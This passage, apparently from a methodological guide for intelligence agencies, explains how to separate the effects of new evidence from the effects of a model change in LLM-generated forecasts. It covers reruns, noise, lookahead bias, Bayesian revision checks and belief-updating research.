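An agency that uses the same ten wordings both times should subtract January's answer from June's for each wording and then average the ten differences. If one wording always produces high answers, that excess cancels out.

These figures assume fixed evidence files. If the system does its own searching and the standard deviation between files is 4 points, as in the earlier example, the averages from two files could differ by about 11 points no matter how many runs the tester did on each.

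### Separating the new system from the new evidence

In a baseline rerun, the new system assesses January's evidence file, with January's wording and dates and with searching disabled. Suppose the average is 78 percent. The old system gave 70 on the same evidence, so the 8-point difference comes from the system. The remaining 6 points, from 78 to 84, come from the evidence, including the later 90-day period that the June question covers.

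With ten runs per average, the 95 percent interval is roughly 4.5 to 11.5 points for the effect of the system and 2.5 to 9.5 for the effect of the evidence. Both effects are more than chance, but the analyst can't tell which is larger. Attributing the whole increase to new reporting would more than double the estimated effect of that reporting.

The old system can also assess the June file, which completes a table of four cells.

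| | January file | June file |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 70% | 77% |
| New system | 78% | 84% |

Under the old system, the new evidence adds 7 points instead of 6. Switching to the new system adds 7 points on the June file instead of 8. Both breakdowns add up to 14, and neither is more correct, since they differ only in which change comes first. The one-point difference between them depends on all four averages and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The analyst can average the two breakdowns, which gives 6.5 points for the evidence and 7.5 for the system, each plus or minus 2.5.

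"About half" is precise enough for the reader. The product might read: "We now judge that the ceasefire is very likely to hold. In January we judged this likely. About half of the increase reflects new reporting, and the rest reflects a change in our analytic software." In these averages, neither change alone was enough to take the estimate past 80 percent, so naming only the new reporting would give the wrong reason for the move from "likely" to "very likely."

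A larger discrepancy needs different treatment. If the old system gave 71 on the June file, the new evidence would move the old system's figure by 1 point and the new system's by 6. The 5-point discrepancy would be about twice its standard error, which suggests that the new model responds to something in the June file that the old one did not. An average of 3.5 points would describe neither system. The analyst should keep both figures and find the documents that caused the discrepancy before she publishes.

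### What a newer model may already know

January's question covered the 90 days to April. If the new model's training data run to May, the model may have learned that the ceasefire held, and its 78 percent would reflect later events as well as the January file. In the baseline rerun, this lookahead bias makes the effect of new information look like an effect of the system.

*DatedGPT* (2026) separates the two for financial headlines by comparing a model trained only on text from before the headlines with a later model of the same family. It attributes the difference between their signals to later knowledge. An agency will seldom have such a matched pair. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers an easier check. It gives the model only a company and a date and asks for the outcome. The model should abstain if it has never seen coverage of that date, but will answer confidently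 if it has memorised that coverage. The agency could ask its new model about the ceasefire in the same way, without giving it the evidence file.

If the new model's training data includes the outcome, the analyst should estimate the effect of the evidence from the old system's two cells. The old model was already in use in January, so its training data cannot include what happened afterwards unless the vendor has updated it since. The 7-point estimate from those cells is therefore free of this error.

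### When the vendor has retired the old model

The agency can still do the baseline rerun after the old model is gone, because the rerun needs only the new system and the January file. But it can no longer run the fourth cell, which helps protect against lookahead bias, or add runs to the January result to make it more precise. If the record held just one January run, the 8-point difference between that run's 70 and a ten-run average of 78 would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 8.2 points, so the apparent effect of the system could be chance.

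Vendors give limited warning before they retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days, according to its *Model deprecations*. It announced on 5 June 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and withdrew the model on 5 August. Editions of a quarterly assessment are about 90 days apart, so a vendor could announce a model's retirement and withdraw it between two editions.

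Biomedical researchers already have this problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of language models in research paper abstracts. For 42 percent of these mentions, the vendor had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, a month after the measurements, a provider withdrew four of the eight model variants in the paper's main comparison.

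The agency's best protection is to run both systems on the latest evidence files as soon as the vendor announces a retirement date for the old model. If the vendor withdraws the old model in April, the agency will at least have compared the two on April's file. The agency could also use an open model and store its weights, the numbers set during training, as Wolfrath and colleagues recommend for work that must remain reproducible. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) cautions that hardware and software versions can still affect the results.

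An agency that rents its models has fewer choices. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but requests to retired models still fail. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model may stay available longer there.

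Even when the old model is available, its settings may not work on the new one. Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default on Claude 4.7 and later models. If the January runs used a low temperature, the measured effect of switching to one of these models includes the effect of changing the temperature.

As a last resort, an agency could estimate the system's effect from other questions it had run on both models, but this works poorly for a single judgment. If the new model raised answers by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 6 between questions, its effect on the ceasefire question could be from −7 to 17 points. The analyst would do better to report the three cells and say that she could not check the breakdown a second way.

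### What averaging gains

Averaging forecasts makes changes easier to detect and can also improve accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On 498 questions, single forecasts scored 0.1182 and averages of ten scored 0.1140. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts improved consistency much more than accuracy. It reduced a measure of inconsistency between forecasts for a question and its negation by 76 percent and lowered the Brier score by 6.6 percent.

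A program should calculate the average. When *AIA Forecaster* asked a language model to read the ten forecasts and weigh them up, the result scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The score improved to 0.1125 when the paper instead had the model identify what the forecasts disagreed about, search for information that could settle it, and replace the average only when it was highly confident. An agency that copies this method should add whatever the search finds to the evidence file and record the extra step as part of the system.

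### When an average hides two conclusions

An average can fall between two groups of runs as well as between two groups of wordings. If six runs give 90 percent and four give 40 percent, the average is 70 percent. If the runs split over whether a militia will obey its leaders, for example, the reader would learn more from that disagreement than from the average.

The split also changes the significance test. Suppose that in June nine runs give 90 and one gives 40, for an average of 85. The standard deviations are now about 25 and 15 points instead of 4, and the standard error of the difference is about 9, so the 15-point increase could be chance. If it is real, it should be described as fewer runs reaching the pessimistic conclusion, because no individual estimate moved from 70 to 85.

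Plotting the runs before averaging them reveals a split like this. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reporting the distribution for each item when scores vary, because an average can hide systematic disagreement. A split may also mean that some runs missed a document. Cao and colleagues' agent took ceasefire news into account in only about half of its stock forecasts, though they found that the news had been a dominant cause of that day's market rise. In such a case the analyst should determine whether the document matters, since averaging would give it half its proper weight.

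### Why repeats do not remove shared error

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error recurs in every run, which repetition can do little to reduce. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The researchers split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to each answer. For the median model, the common part accounted for about 91 percent of the variance.

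Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. It would have fallen by 74 to 79 percent if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question. If $\rho$ is the shared proportion of the variance, $N$ answers are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.906$, 30 answers are worth about 1.1. Most of these models were small, and estimating a quantity differs from forecasting a ceasefire, so the percentages may not carry over. The modest accuracy gains from averaging forecasts do point the same way.

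The formula applies to accuracy, but for detecting a change in the system's answers, ten independent runs still count as ten observations. Runs are no longer independent if each has access to the others' answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model debate for three rounds, the spread within each group fell by 93 percent, but the shared error remained. An agency that calculated a standard error from the spread of such runs would find almost any difference statistically significant.

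Adding other models helps somewhat, but their errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

If the shared error follows a known pattern, the agency can correct for it. *AIA Forecaster* found that models give estimates too close to 50 percent, and improved their scores by raising the odds to the power of 1.73. But if the agency added this correction between January and June, a 70 percent estimate would become 81 percent, and "likely" would become "very likely", even with the same model and documents. The agency therefore has to apply the correction to both estimates or attribute the change it causes to the system.

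### How many runs are worth paying for

*AIA Forecaster* found that accuracy improved a lot from one run to five and modestly from five to 15, and settled on ten. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), which had a model score one image 5,000 times, chose to average 50 scores because adding more made the average only slightly more stable. The right number depends on how much the answers vary, so neither ten nor 50 is a general rule. In the CFO study, repeated answers had a standard deviation of 2.22 points, so an average of three was about as precise as an average of ten would be with a standard deviation of 4.

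*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how narrow the interval must be, then running the system until it is that narrow. The tester should not stop because a difference has just become significant, since repeated checking makes it more likely that one will appear by chance. A small pilot can also mislead. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) points out that if a tester draws samples of nine from only ten runs, the samples will look more stable than sets of nine new runs would, because they share nearly all their runs.

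With ten runs per cell, the four-cell comparison takes 40 runs. January's ten are on file and June's ten are needed anyway, so the comparison adds 20. That is little extra work for a major judgment, but perhaps too much for every line of a daily report. For daily reports, the agency could run the comparison only on judgments that appear to have changed.

For testing a new system on many questions, adding questions is usually better than adding runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14 percent, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems. The best number of runs per question was

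$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}$$

where $\mu_w$ is the variance between runs on one question, $\sigma_b^2$ the variance between questions, $c_p$ the cost of preparing a question and $c_g$ the cost of a run. The ratio of the variances was 0.28 in their data. If an agency had the same ratio, and preparing a question with a checked evidence file cost as much as 100 runs, about five runs per question would be best.

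A tester would be wrong to count ten runs on each of 20 questions as 200 separate pieces of evidence about the system. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which every rerun returns the same answer. The reruns then add no information, but a tester who counts them separately can make any difference look as significant as they like by adding more of them.

### When a change deserves mention

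With enough runs, even a trivial difference will pass the significance test. With 1,000 runs on each side, a rise from 70 to 70.5 percent would pass. The directive sets no minimum size for a difference to count as a real change, so the agency needs to set its own, preferably before anyone sees the June result.

A workable rule would be to report a change if it is larger than chance would explain and either reaches 10 percentage points or at least doubles or halves the odds. The odds condition matters for rare events. A rise from 1 to 4 percent is only 3 points and stays within "almost no chance", but the event has become four times as probable. The threshold for reporting should be lower when a reader is known to act at a particular probability. An official who will evacuate an embassy at 20 percent needs to hear about a rise from 12 to 19 percent, although both are "very unlikely".

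The rule also applies to large moves within one band. If the estimate rises from 58 to 77 percent, "we continue to judge this likely" is accurate but omits the 19-point increase. The analyst could write that the event is still likely and that the estimate has risen from near the bottom of that range to near the top.

The opposite problem arises at a boundary, where chance variation can change the word, as in the earlier example of a move from 54 to 56 percent. The agency could keep the old word until the estimate is clearly past the boundary, but then the new judgment would depend on an earlier one, which is hard to reconcile with the objectivity standard. It is more honest to use the new word, print both numbers and say that the difference is within normal variation.

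Analysts also need evidence to say that a judgment is unchanged. Suppose June's estimate is 2 points above January's. With ten runs in each month, the true change is probably between −1.5 and 5.5 points, so the analyst can rule out a change of 10. With one run in each month, the interval is −9 to 13, and the analyst can't rule out a change large enough to report.

### Gradual drift

Comparing each judgment with the first in its series, as well as with the previous one, also helps analysts detect gradual change when each step is too small for the significance test. If four quarterly averages are 60, 63, 66 and 69 percent, with ten runs each, no step exceeds the 3.5-point limit, but the third average is 6 points above the first. The agency should keep to one reference edition, because if analysts compared each new estimate with ten earlier ones, the chance of at least one false alarm could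 approach 40 percent.

The drift might come from slow change in the region or from a series of small software updates. Rerunning the system on a frozen set of evidence files can help tell which, because any lasting shift in its answers to them must come from the system. Software developers already do something similar. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe nightly tests to check whether a new version of their agent performs worse than the last. The tests use 16 coding tasks, each with two kinds of simulated user, and they keep the set small so that it can run often.

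An agency can also use its baseline reruns to put old and new estimates on the same scale, much as statisticians revise earlier figures after changing how they calculate unemployment. In the ceasefire example, the agency would leave its published record unchanged, but a chart of the new system's estimates would start at 78 percent in January, with a note that the agency published 70 percent at the time.

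Frozen files about real events lose their value as newer models are trained on accounts of how those events ended. Some files in the set should therefore describe invented countries and crises, and the agency should never publish those files.

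## Checking that the revision fits the new evidence

A baseline rerun shows how far new evidence moved a judgment, but the move may be the wrong size. An ambiguous report might swing a system's estimate by 30 points, and a decisive one might barely shift it. An analyst can check a single revision with Bayes' rule, but she needs a record of many revisions to find out whether the system habitually revises its estimates too much or too little.

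### What a revision implies about the evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 31 percent means odds of 31 to 69, or about 0.45. For a hypothesis $H$ and new evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

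The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

In the January record, the probability that the government would close the border by 12 April was 31 percent. Suppose a source reports in February that troops have arrived at the crossings. The analyst thinks such a report is four times as probable if the government is going to close the border as if it isn't. The odds rise from 0.45 to 1.8, which is a probability of 64 percent, or "likely".

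She can also work backwards from the system's answer. If its average jumps from 31 to 85 percent, the odds have grown by a factor of 12.6, which implies that troops are 12.6 times as likely to arrive when a closure is coming as when it isn't. She may doubt that, because troops also arrive for exercises and smuggling patrols. If the average rises only to 35 percent, the implied ratio is 1.2, and the system has given the report almost no weight. Her own ratio of four is also a judgment, but she can now argue about a specific number.

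A change in percentage points is a poor measure of how much weight a system gave the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of four raises a probability of 5 percent to 17 percent, but raises 90 percent only to 97. In the ceasefire example, the June file moved the old system 7 points, from 70 to 77 percent, and the new one 6 points, from 78 to 84. The implied likelihood ratios are 1.43 and 1.48, so the two systems gave the new evidence nearly the same weight. Run-to-run variation makes these ratios imprecise. With ten runs per average, the new system's ratio could be from about 1.2 to 2.0. Bayes' rule also strictly applies only while the event stays the same, so both ratios include the effect of moving to a later 90-day period.

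When an analyst multiplies the ratios of several reports, each ratio should reflect only what that report adds to the others. A second, independent report of troops with a ratio of four would raise the probability from 64 to 88 percent. If the second report only repeats the first source, its ratio is close to one and the probability should stay at about 64 percent. A tester can check for double counting by adding a reworded copy of a report to the evidence file and rerunning the system. If the estimate rises, the system is counting the same source twice.

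### Revisions should not be predictable

An analyst who gives the border closure 31 percent today and expects to give it 45 percent next month already has a reason to go above 31. This is the martingale property. For a rational forecaster, the expected value of the next forecast equals the current one:

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t$$

The property concerns the average revision, which can differ from the most probable one. Suppose again that the risk of closure is constant over the 90 days. After 45 days there is a 17 percent chance that the government has closed the border, which takes the forecast to 100, and an 83 percent chance that it hasn't, which takes the forecast down to 17. The forecast will probably fall, but the average of the two results, weighted by probability, is still 31. An agency that only counted rises and falls would wrongly find bias in the forecasts for almost any question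 with a deadline.

Wilkinson and Ferro connect this property to calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and how often events occur, in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026). They prove that a series of forecasts for one event is calibrated, even given all the earlier forecasts, if and only if the forecasts and the final outcome together form a martingale. The forecaster must keep using the information behind earlier forecasts while it remains relevant. An agency violates that condition if the June evidence file omits the January document on customs revenue, which is still valid.

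A simpler check, from the economist William Nordhaus, is whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The quarterly averages in the previous section, 60, 63, 66 and 69 percent, rise three times in a row. If rises and falls are equally probable, a rational forecaster would produce three rises about one time in eight, so one such series is only weak evidence of a problem. The same pattern on many questions would suggest that the system responds too slowly to news. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that Nordhaus's check is not a significance test without further assumptions, and they propose a test that doesn't need those assumptions.

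### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster who learns something should, on average, become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this into a test. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, the two match on average:

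$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2\right] = E\left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

The result follows from the martingale property. Because the average of $p_1$ is $p_0$, the expected squared change in one step is $E[p_1^2]-p_0^2$. That equals $p_0(1-p_0)-E[p_1(1-p_1)]$, the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives the formula.

A forecast that goes from 50 percent to 80, back to 50, up to 80 and back to 50 has a movement of 0.36 but ends as uncertain as it started. One that climbs from 50 to 100 in ten steps of 5 points removes all 0.25 of the uncertainty with a movement of only 0.025, and its later steps are predictable after the first few. Either path could occur by chance on a single question, so the test compares average movement with the average reduction in uncertainty over many questions.

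Run-to-run noise can make a well-behaved system fail this test. Suppose an agency runs its system once a week for half a year on a question that starts at even odds, and nothing relevant happens. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 4 points, the expected squared change from one week to the next is $2 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0032$. The 26 forecasts contain 25 changes, so noise alone adds about 0.08 of movement. That is almost a third of the 0.25 expected when a forecast goes from even odds to certainty, yet uncertainty hasn't fallen. A reviewer would wrongly conclude that the system overreacts to the weekly news. Averaging ten runs each week would reduce the false movement to 0.008.

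The agency can also subtract the expected noise, $2\sigma^2$ per change, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across its identical runs. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, estimate it from the forecasts themselves. A forecast that is too high by chance makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small, so noise causes successive changes to reverse, and they estimate the noise from the amount of reversal. An agency that can rerun its system has a better estimate, because a system that overreacts and then corrects itself also produces reversals, and their method could subtract some of that overreaction.

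### Comparing revisions with human forecasters

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared models' revisions with people's, rather than checking a model's forecasts against each other. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, uses yes-or-no questions that had at least 100 forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. They treated each substantive user comment as a sign of news, searched for articles from the week before it and kept the one closest to it in meaning. This produced 1,613 question-and-article pairs.

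Each model rated the event's likelihood twice, on a scale from 1 to 10. The first prompt gave the question and its opening date, and the second gave a later date and the article's title and headline. The researchers labelled the change in rating "up", "down" or "still" and compared that label with the one for the community forecast over the same period. They tested six open models, three of them trained to reason before answering. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which made them all much smaller than the leading commercial models.

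The best score was 0.35, from a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and the lowest was 0.22. Picking one of the three labels at random would score 0.33 on average. Confidence estimates based on the models' token probabilities gave similar results. When the researchers asked directly, without ratings, whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 0.49.

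The larger models scored lower when given more news. When the prompt included every news item since the opening date, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.35 to 0.32, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.34 to 0.30. When the 8-billion-parameter model was asked for the direction alone, the same change lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.44. An evidence file that grows each month with nothing removed could have a similar effect, with old reports obscuring the latest one.

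These figures barely support the abstract's claim that models "often track the correct update direction". The best model did about as well as guessing when the researchers calculated the direction from its ratings. Even a score of 0.49 means the label was wrong about half of the time. The larger models also leaned heavily towards "still", and the paper gives no score for always answering "still", so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.49 comes from understanding the news.

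The low scores also overstate the models' failings. The smallest possible revision on a scale of 1 to 10 is about 10 percentage points, but the researchers counted any movement in the community forecast as a change. If the community went from 68 to 69 percent and a model sensibly stayed at 7, it was marked wrong on direction. The community may also have moved for reasons that weren't in the headline. For the same reasons, the abstract's other claim, that models' revisions are much too small, needs testing on a finer scale before an agency relies on it.

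Sampling adds to the problem because the models answered at a temperature of 0.6. Yuan and colleagues call subtracting two noisy estimates "fragile". If the right revision is 3 points and each estimate has a standard deviation of 4, the difference will have the wrong sign about 30 percent of the time. Averaging ten runs for each estimate reduces that to about 5 percent.

Asking for the direction separately is still a useful cross-check. In the informed comparison, after the blind runs, the agency could ask the system whether each new document should raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the system rates most of the documents as making a closure less likely but the blind average has gone up, the analyst should find out why before she publishes.

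### Reasoning that reinforces itself

A model can also change its estimate while it reasons, with no new evidence at all. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether that reasoning pushes a model further in the direction it already leaned, which they call belief entrenchment. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the changes:

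$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

Here $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before a step, $\Delta b$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is what the line doesn't explain. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational forecaster. With a slope of 0.1, if a forecaster starts at 80 percent on one question and 20 percent on another, the first forecast will on average rise by 6 points more than the second (or fall by 6 points less).

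The study covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and standing instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. These are effects per step, so they can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, as the average slope was 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no instruction. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

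In forecasting, setups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. He et al. did not find this link for the academic papers. Many of the forecasting setups did about as well as always answering 50 percent, and a forecaster with that little skill loses accuracy by moving away from 50 for almost any reason. The link may therefore be weaker in better systems. A positive slope also doesn't show which estimate was at fault. If the first estimate is too close to 50 percent, as models' estimates were in *AIA Forecaster*, a predictable move away from 50 can improve it.

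Noise in the first estimate biases the slope downward. A first reading that is too high by chance will usually come before a lower one, so the model appears to be retreating from its belief. Akke and colleagues show that for a rational forecaster, the measured slope tends towards

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(b)+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\text{Var}(b)$ is the variance of the true beliefs across the data. If the noise is 4 points and the beliefs have a standard deviation of 20, the bias is about −0.038. That is almost exactly enough to cancel He and colleagues' average of 0.037 for forecasting. Because they did not correct for noise in GPT-4o's readings, they may have underestimated entrenchment.

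The correction needs three successive readings. Instead of relating the latest change to the belief just before it, it uses the reading before that, $b_{t-1}$:

$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}$$

Here $\Delta b_t = b_{t+1} - b_t$, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. The noise in $b_{t-1}$ is not part of $\Delta b_t$, so it can't create a false relationship. Akke and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated series from a perfectly rational forecaster with added noise. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, which would have counted as overreaction. The corrected slope was 0.002, close enough to zero for chance to explain the difference.

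An agency with only two editions of an assessment can get the same protection by splitting January's runs in half. It uses the average of one half as the starting belief and measures the change from the average of the other, so chance errors in the starting belief no longer affect the measured change.

| Forecaster | Movement compared with the fall in uncertainty | Slope | Successive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
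| Rational | Equal | Zero | Uncorrelated |
| Reacts too much | More | Negative | Tend to reverse |
| Reacts too little | Less | Positive | Tend to continue |
| Rational, with noisy readings | More | Negative | Tend to reverse |

The second and last rows match, so an agency can't diagnose overreaction until it has measured run-to-run variation.

### Results from frontier models

Akke and colleagues applied the corrected tests to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model acted as a chemist with a small budget, choosing batches of experiments over ten rounds to find the best combination of ingredients or conditions. The researchers simulated the experiments by looking up results from earlier studies. They used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from each model's reasoning, the probability it assigned to each option, such as a particular solvent, being part of the best combination.

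Every model overreacted to new results, whether the prompt named the chemicals or replaced them with unrelated words such as car brands and birds. Knowledge of chemistry was therefore not enough to prevent the overreaction. The models' beliefs changed about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. Beliefs estimated from the experiments the models chose, rather than from their reasoning, showed a similar pattern.

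This differs from the other two studies, which found entrenchment and revisions that were too small, but those studies also tested different conditions. He and colleagues gave their models no new external evidence, and Yuan and colleagues tested small models on single headlines. The strength of the evidence may also matter. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Akke and colleagues cite a study in which language models did the same in card-drawing tasks.

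If that pattern holds for intelligence reporting, a system would overreact to routine daily reports and underreact to the rare decisive one. An agency can test this with its invented countries by adding a document that describes a warning sensor. The sensor gives an alarm before 80 percent of closures and in 20 percent of comparable periods without a closure. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of four, and Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. Repeating the test with ratios of 1.2 and 20 would show whether the system's error changes direction.

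### Keeping a running summary

A system that reads a growing set of documents has to work out its position from scratch each time. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, instead had a forecasting agent write and update a structured note as it searched. The note contained a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. He compared versions with and without the note on 400 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half about data series such as share prices.

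Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, where higher is better and always answering 50 percent scores 50. The note raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.2 to 70.8, which could be due to chance.

The note also made the Gemini models more consistent. On the market questions, the average standard deviation across five trials fell from 9.4 to 3.0 points for Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Flash, while it rose slightly for GPT-5.4. But these prompts included the current market price or crowd forecast, and the note may have helped the models stay close to that figure. An analyst working on a border closure usually has no such figure, so the gain in consistency could be smaller there.

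Murphy also tried explicit Bayesian updating, in which a program does the arithmetic. For each search result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate request how typical it would be if it weren't. The program added 0.5 to each rating to avoid division by zero, and took their ratio as a stand-in for the likelihood ratio. It then combined the results:

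$$\log \text{odds}_T = \log \text{odds}_0 + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{r_t(1)+0.5}{r_t(0)+0.5}$$

Here $r_t(1)$ and $r_t(0)$ are the two ratings. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The factor $\alpha$ reduces the weight of every result to allow for overlapping reports. With ratings of 8 and 3, the ratio is about 2.4, but an $\alpha$ of 0.35 reduces its effect to about 1.4.

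On 80 questions, the best explicit version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 when the model revised its own probability. The starting forecast, without any search results, scored 63.1. The explicit method did worse than the model's own revision even though Murphy favoured it by choosing the value of $\alpha$ that worked best on those same questions. Asking the model directly for the likelihood ratio did even worse, and the ratios were often in the wrong direction. An agency therefore shouldn't let a program replace the system's judgment with ratios the model supplies. The analyst's own ratio is still useful for questioning a revision, since she knows things about the source that the model may not.

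One of Murphy's examples shows why an erratic series of revisions can still end in a good forecast. The agent had to predict whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one trial, it started at 50 percent and fell to 5 after reading that attempts at renaming usually fail. It raised its estimate to 65 when it found President Trump's executive order and Google's new map label, and kept it there through seven more steps. As it submitted its answer, it lowered the estimate to 28 because it had finally recognised that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that someone has to edit by hand.

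The movement in that trial is 0.70, while uncertainty fell by only about 0.05. The trial looks very erratic by Augenblick and Rabin's test, but WorldAtlas did not display the name in time, and this was the most accurate of the five trials. The last drop came from the agent combining facts it already had, without a new search result. Under the directive, that drop would count as different reasoning, and an analyst looking for a new document to explain it would find none.

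Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed stability more directly in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had language models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session, with the earlier answers visible. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Because the model had received no new information, this drift violated the martingale property. Starting the session with five answers drawn in separate sessions removed most of the drift, and extra training also reduced it. The researchers report no loss of accuracy. But a model given its own earlier answers may settle partly because it is anchored to them, and the experiment included no new evidence that should have changed its answers. An agency that adopted the method would still need to check that the system responds to new evidence.

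### Small steps in human forecasting

People who forecast well tend to revise often and by small amounts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found this pattern in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), where they analysed more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year forecasting tournament. They measured separately how often forecasters revised, how far they moved each time, and how often they returned to a question only to confirm the old forecast. Small changes early on were a sign of skill, and forecasters who tended to change their forecasts rather than confirm them improved more over time.

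The last finding bears on the change standard, whose lighter rule for recurrent products makes confirmation the easiest choice.

In Scientific American, the researchers described an experiment that gave one hour of training to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random. The trained group then made smaller, more frequent revisions and was more accurate. The experiment shows that training can change how people revise, but it doesn't prove that smaller revisions caused the gain in accuracy, because the training may have helped in other ways.

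It is better to rerun the assessment whenever relevant reporting arrives and let the evidence determine the size of each change. An agency can't get the benefit by telling its system to make small changes, because a decisive report calls for a large one, and a limit on the size of revisions would spread the report's effect over several weeks of predictable rises.

If an agency reruns an analysis frequently, it needs to base each estimate on enough runs, because noise also produces small, frequent changes that might look like a careful forecaster's updates. If the agency published a single run every week while nothing happened, successive changes would have a correlation of −0.5, so on average half of each week's change would reverse the following week.

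## Writing the reason for a change and testing whether it is true

The analyst now has three estimates for the ceasefire. The old system gave 70 percent in January, and the new system gives 78 percent on January's evidence file and 84 percent on June's. She has to tell the reader why the judgment changed. The quickest way to get a reason is to ask the system, but it will almost certainly give one whether or not it is true.

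### Why a model can explain a chance difference

Suppose two runs on the January file give 66 and 74 percent purely by chance, and an analyst asks a model to explain the difference. The model can draw on the different justifications in the two answers, one of which may stress the truce monitors and the other the history of broken agreements. But the text doesn't record the random draws that separated the runs. When people write about why an estimate rose, they usually cite events, and a model trained on such writing will tend to do the same.

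An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the judgment, and plausible if readers find it convincing. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which people found models' self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped predict the model's behaviour.

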